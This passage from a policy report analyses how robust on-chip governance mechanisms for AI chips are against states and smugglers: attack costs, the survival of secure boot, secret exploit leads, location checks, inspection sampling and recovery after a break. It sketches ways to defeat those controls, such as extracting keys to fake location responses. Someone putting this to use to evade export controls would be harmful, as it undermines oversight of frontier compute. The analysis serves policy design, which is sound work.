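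Physical attacks can pass the test, though the work per chip varies. The table's second row assumes a technician needs a day to fit each chip with an add-on like those sold for consoles. The third row uses IOActive's estimate of one to two days per chip for reading the RP2350's memory with a laboratory instrument. That estimate is only a rough guide to how long other laboratory attacks would take.

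| Attack | Work per chip | Work for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in shared code | almost none | little more than for one |
| Soldered add-on | 1 technician-day | 400 technicians for a year |
| Laboratory instrument | 1 to 2 machine-days | about 270 to 550 machines for a year |

Ansari calls it economically implausible, even for a state, to edit or probe thousands of chips one by one. That is less certain when the chips are this valuable. Buying 550 instruments at $500,000 each would cost $275 million, less than a tenth of the price of the cluster. Finding enough skilled operators and avoiding damage would be harder. If one chip in ten failed, the state would lose $300 million of hardware. A government under export controls may also be unable to replace the chips it breaks, whereas hobbyists who ruined a console bought another.

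The owner also needs the maker after the sale, for spare parts, new drivers and eventually newer chips. The maker can withhold all of these from an owner it suspects, much as Microsoft banned modified consoles from its online service. This pressure weakens as a country learns to make its own chips. Ansari estimates that the leverage from concentrated chip manufacturing could erode by about 2032, or by 2036 on a more optimistic view.

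Large clusters are also hard to hide, unlike a modified Xbox 360 in a living room. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect satellite images to reveal undeclared data centres, which inspectors could then visit.

### How much of a chip's working life a rule covers

The following example is original to this report. Suppose a model of AI chip sells evenly over two years and each chip works for five, so the last ones retire seven years after launch. Suppose too that a break frees every chip at once and that the maker can't repair it. Then

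share covered = years of work done before the break / all years of work

with the years added up over all the chips. If the break comes four years after launch, the oldest chips have worked for four years and the newest for two. The average is three years out of five, or 60%.

A state may have broken the chip before the public knew. The last column shows what the rule covered if the state had a secret three-year lead.

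| Public break after launch | Covered if nobody broke it earlier | Covered with a three-year secret lead |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 0% |
| 4 years | 60% | 5% |
| 7 years | 100% | 60% |

With the secret lead, the seven-year case becomes the same as the four-year case. A regulator relying on public information would believe the rule had worked perfectly.

The median console or phone design lasted 8.5 years in public. Against an attacker with a three-year secret lead, a chip that did equally well would be covered for 89% of its working life. A chip that fell after two years, the time Gaasedelen needed, would be covered for 20%, and one that fell after five months, as the RP2350 did, would be covered for less than 1%. The prediction therefore depends far more on when a capable attacker starts than on the average past survival time.

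The percentages count every year of work equally, but chips are most valuable when new. The 40% of working life left after a break in the fourth year therefore overstates the harm. The harm could still be large, because for 100,000 chips that 40% is two years of work by the whole cluster, enough for about 24 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each.

Evidence from software suggests that a lead of three years is quite ordinary. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, studied more than 200 exploits for flaws that vendors had not fixed when researchers found them. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average before the flaws became public. About a quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. If flaws come to light at a constant rate, the share still secret after three years is

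e^(−3/6.9) ≈ 65%

In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed only 5.7% of the flaws in a secret stockpile. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the dataset is small and may be unusual. The figure also counts only flaws that became public, so it leaves out any that another intelligence service found and kept secret.

An attacker who secretly breaks an AI chip could stay ahead of public research for longer than one who breaks a console. Consoles are cheap enough for thousands of people to experiment on, whereas few independent researchers can afford to ruin a data-centre chip. With fewer people looking, a chip may go many years without a public break, and that would be only weak evidence that no state had broken it.

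### Licences, location checks and treaties

The same flaw matters more for some rules than for others. The table gives a judgment for each mechanism in each of the three adversarial settings that CNAS distinguishes.

| Mechanism | Minimally adversarial | Covertly adversarial | Openly adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | existing anti-rollback is probably enough | works until somebody finds an attack that is cheap to repeat | delays the owner by months or a few years |
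| Location checks | work well | work if each chip's key stays secret and inspectors visit | show only that chips have gone missing |
| Treaty verification | chip reports are probably enough | needs inspections and evidence from outside the chip | gives warning that a party has left |

CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) reports that Nvidia's latest data-centre chips have rollback protection, but that it is probably not robust against somebody with physical access. That is good enough for licensing a large cloud company, which does not want to take its servers apart. Covert cheating is harder than it first appears for a known owner, who would have to keep buying licences to avoid attention while secretly doing more work than they allow. A smuggler does not need to keep renewing, because the regulator does not expect renewals for smuggled chips. But the smuggler has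 to defeat the licence on every chip, so a flaw common to all of them would be most damaging in this case. Against an open adversary, the two years of work on the Xbox One are a reasonable guess at the delay, though a larger team might need less.

CNAS describes a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Location checks that required each chip to answer a nearby server every week would have exposed the move within days. To hide it, the smuggler would have needed to extract the chips' keys and leave a device in Malaysia that used them to answer the server. TEE.fail describes an inexpensive way to extract comparable keys from server processors, so a regulator shouldn't rely on the answers alone.

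A regulator who converts delays into distances using the typical speed of internet traffic can also be misled. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner with a private line or satellite link could then make a chip seem closer to the server than it is. Using the speed of light avoids this error but leaves a larger area in which the chip might be.

Treaties mostly belong in the middle column, since a government that signs one and cheats would want to keep the benefits of membership. Such a government has laboratories, can keep its engineers quiet, and may need to alter only a few chips to connect clusters that are supposed to be separate. The mechanisms that treaties need most, such as on-chip metering and proof of how a model was trained, are also the least mature in Ansari's survey. Even after chip firms develop them, it would take an estimated four years for enough of the new chips to come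 into use.

### The copy-protection objection

Rohlf calls hardware governance "conceptually very similar" to copy protection for films and games. In both cases, the owner holds the device, wants to do something it blocks, and needs to find only one mistake. Rohlf thinks a mechanism must be nearly perfect to have lasting value, and that fixes will be harder to deliver than usual because the adversary holds the chip. CNAS's first report cites the iPhone's Secure Enclave as a success, but Rohlf replies that an adversary would invest far more in evading export controls than anyone invests in an iPhone jailbreak.

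The comparison is incomplete because a chip's computing power, unlike a film, can't be copied. Once one person copies a film, everyone can watch it without breaking the protection themselves, but an owner with 100,000 restricted chips has to unlock all of them. However, a model trained on those chips can be copied as easily as a film, and a licence that fails for three months may give the owner enough time to train one.

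The case histories support Rohlf where one discovery opened every device, as with the Switch's boot ROM flaw, checkm8 and the PlayStation 3's signing key. In those cases, no update could fully repair the units already sold. The histories give less support to the claim that copy protection simply failed. The original Xbox One's protection outlasted the console's time on the market, and Sky remained in business while losing 5% of its revenue to pirate cards.

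Whether a regulator can tolerate a similar loss depends on who gets the chips. If there were two million restricted chips in the world and 5% escaped the restrictions, the 100,000 lost chips might not matter much if they were spread among hundreds of small buyers, but a single government that got them all would have enough for a frontier cluster.

Hendrycks and colleagues answer the objection with a limited claim, that firmware features are "not intended to achieve perfect security" but to work alongside export controls to reduce the number of functioning smuggled chips. As owners replace their chips, the new ones can have stronger protection. This is a good reply for the attackers they have in mind, mainly terrorists and small pariah states. They expect superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, and they consider it implausible to secure AI companies'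 secrets against a superpower, so they don't offer firmware locks as a way to control superpowers.

Rohlf also objects that an adversary will use chips without the mechanism unless every sufficiently powerful chip has it. Better engineering can't solve this problem. China had signalled that it would start at least 18 semiconductor projects in 2024. A state will pay to break a restricted chip only while that is cheaper than smuggling, renting or making an unrestricted one.

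### Tamper evidence and nuclear inspection

Ansari proposes making the mechanism tamper-resistant enough that getting around it would cost companies and criminals more than obeying it. For states, Ansari's standard is that the mechanism be tamper-evident, which CNAS also thinks could be enough where someone can occasionally inspect the hardware.

The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which verifies that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. It compares a country's accounts with what is on site, and uses inspections, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. It tries to detect diversion and does not have to make it impossible. For chips, the equivalents would be a register of serial numbers, visits to data centres and the tamper-evident cameras that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend. They also want officials to verify the disposal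 of chips that owners declare broken or obsolete, so that these can't secretly go back into use.

Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction *p* of the chips in a large cluster has been altered and inspectors take *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Examining 300 chips would give a 95% chance of catching an owner who had altered 1% of the cluster, but only a 26% chance if the owner had altered 0.1%. If the examination destroys the chips, the sample costs $9 million. Sampling therefore works well against an owner who has to alter thousands of chips to escape a licence, but badly against one who needs to alter only a few dozen to join two clusters.

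This calculation assumes that inspectors can choose from all the chips and that an alteration leaves a mark. The Malaysian smuggler got around the first assumption by moving the chips after the visit. The second is doubtful because attackers who bypassed the consoles' version fuses left no mark on the fuses. Evidence of an alteration therefore has to come from something added to the chip, such as a seal, a camera or an enclosure like the IBM 4758's.

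Ansari notes some limits of the nuclear comparison. Inspectors can detect radioactive material at a border, but chips give off no such signal. The IAEA also works with the consent of the countries it inspects and can't remotely shut down their reactors. A government might accept visits from inspectors and still refuse chips that a foreign authority could disable.

### Finding flaws with AI

AI did part of the work in two attacks published in 2026, the Switch 2 jailbreak and Gaasedelen's attack on the Xbox One. They don't yet prove that secure boot is failing sooner, because the Switch 2 jailbreak did not involve secure boot and the Xbox One attack still took two years.

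AI should shorten survival times most where an attacker can do the work on a computer, by reading code and testing ideas in an emulator. Fault injection still needs equipment, real chips and a great many trials, and an AI agent can't make a chip restart faster.

Makers can use the same tools to check a boot ROM, but only before manufacture. After that, the code stays the same while attackers' tools improve. If a chip is designed in 2024 and retired in 2032, attackers will by then have tools eight years newer than its designers had. This is a particular problem for plans that rely on chips already sold, most of which were designed before capable coding agents existed. Newer designs should do better, especially if the boot ROM is public, as Caliptra's is, so that outsiders can search it for mistakes before manufacture.

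A state may also have less time to exploit a flaw in secret, because AI will help independent researchers find flaws sooner. Ablon and Bogart's data end in 2016, before AI could help with this. If AI halved the average life of a secret flaw to 3.45 years, the share lasting at least three years would fall from 65% to about 42%. The maker could then repair firmware flaws earlier. It couldn't repair a flaw in the boot ROM, but the regulator would learn earlier which chips not to trust.

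States would have these tools too, and a country with many AI chips can run many agents. So the governments whose computing a treaty would most need to limit are likely to be among the best equipped to attack the hardware that enforces the limit.

### Recovery after a break

What a maker or regulator can do after a break depends on what the attacker has.

| What the attacker has | Possible response | What remains exposed |
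|---|---|---|
| One chip's attestation key | refuse reports signed with that key | reports already accepted |
| A flaw in replaceable firmware | fix it, raise the minimum version, and tie licences to the fix | chips whose owners refuse the fix and can run without a licence |
| The maker's signing key | move to a new key | chips that never receive the change or have the old public key in boot ROM |
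| A flaw in the boot ROM | replace the chip | every affected chip still in use |

Revocation is easiest when the attacker doesn't control the check. Microsoft could stop accepting the stolen email key because it ran the servers that checked the tokens. Sony had no such control over PlayStation 3s in people's homes. With AI chips, a regulator can reject reports or withhold licences remotely, but it can't revoke a public key on a chip that is offline.

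The maker also has to know that a break has happened before it can respond with a new minimum version. In the Microsoft case, the State Department's alert came about a month after the intrusion began. A government using broken chips in its own buildings would give outsiders much less to notice, so the regulator might keep issuing licences for years.

Replacement worked for pay television because the part that failed was cheap. Replacing 100,000 AI chips would cost about $3 billion, and a regulator would be reluctant to send new chips to an owner it suspected of cheating. Waiting for old chips to wear out costs less. If chips last five years and owners replace them at a steady rate, about 40% of the stock will be new after two years. But an owner who has defeated the protections on its old chips has a strong reason to keep them running for longer.

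A later update can't undo work the chips have already done. If an owner trains a model while the rule is not in force, the update may stop the next training run, but the owner will still have the finished model and can copy it to chips that never had the restriction.
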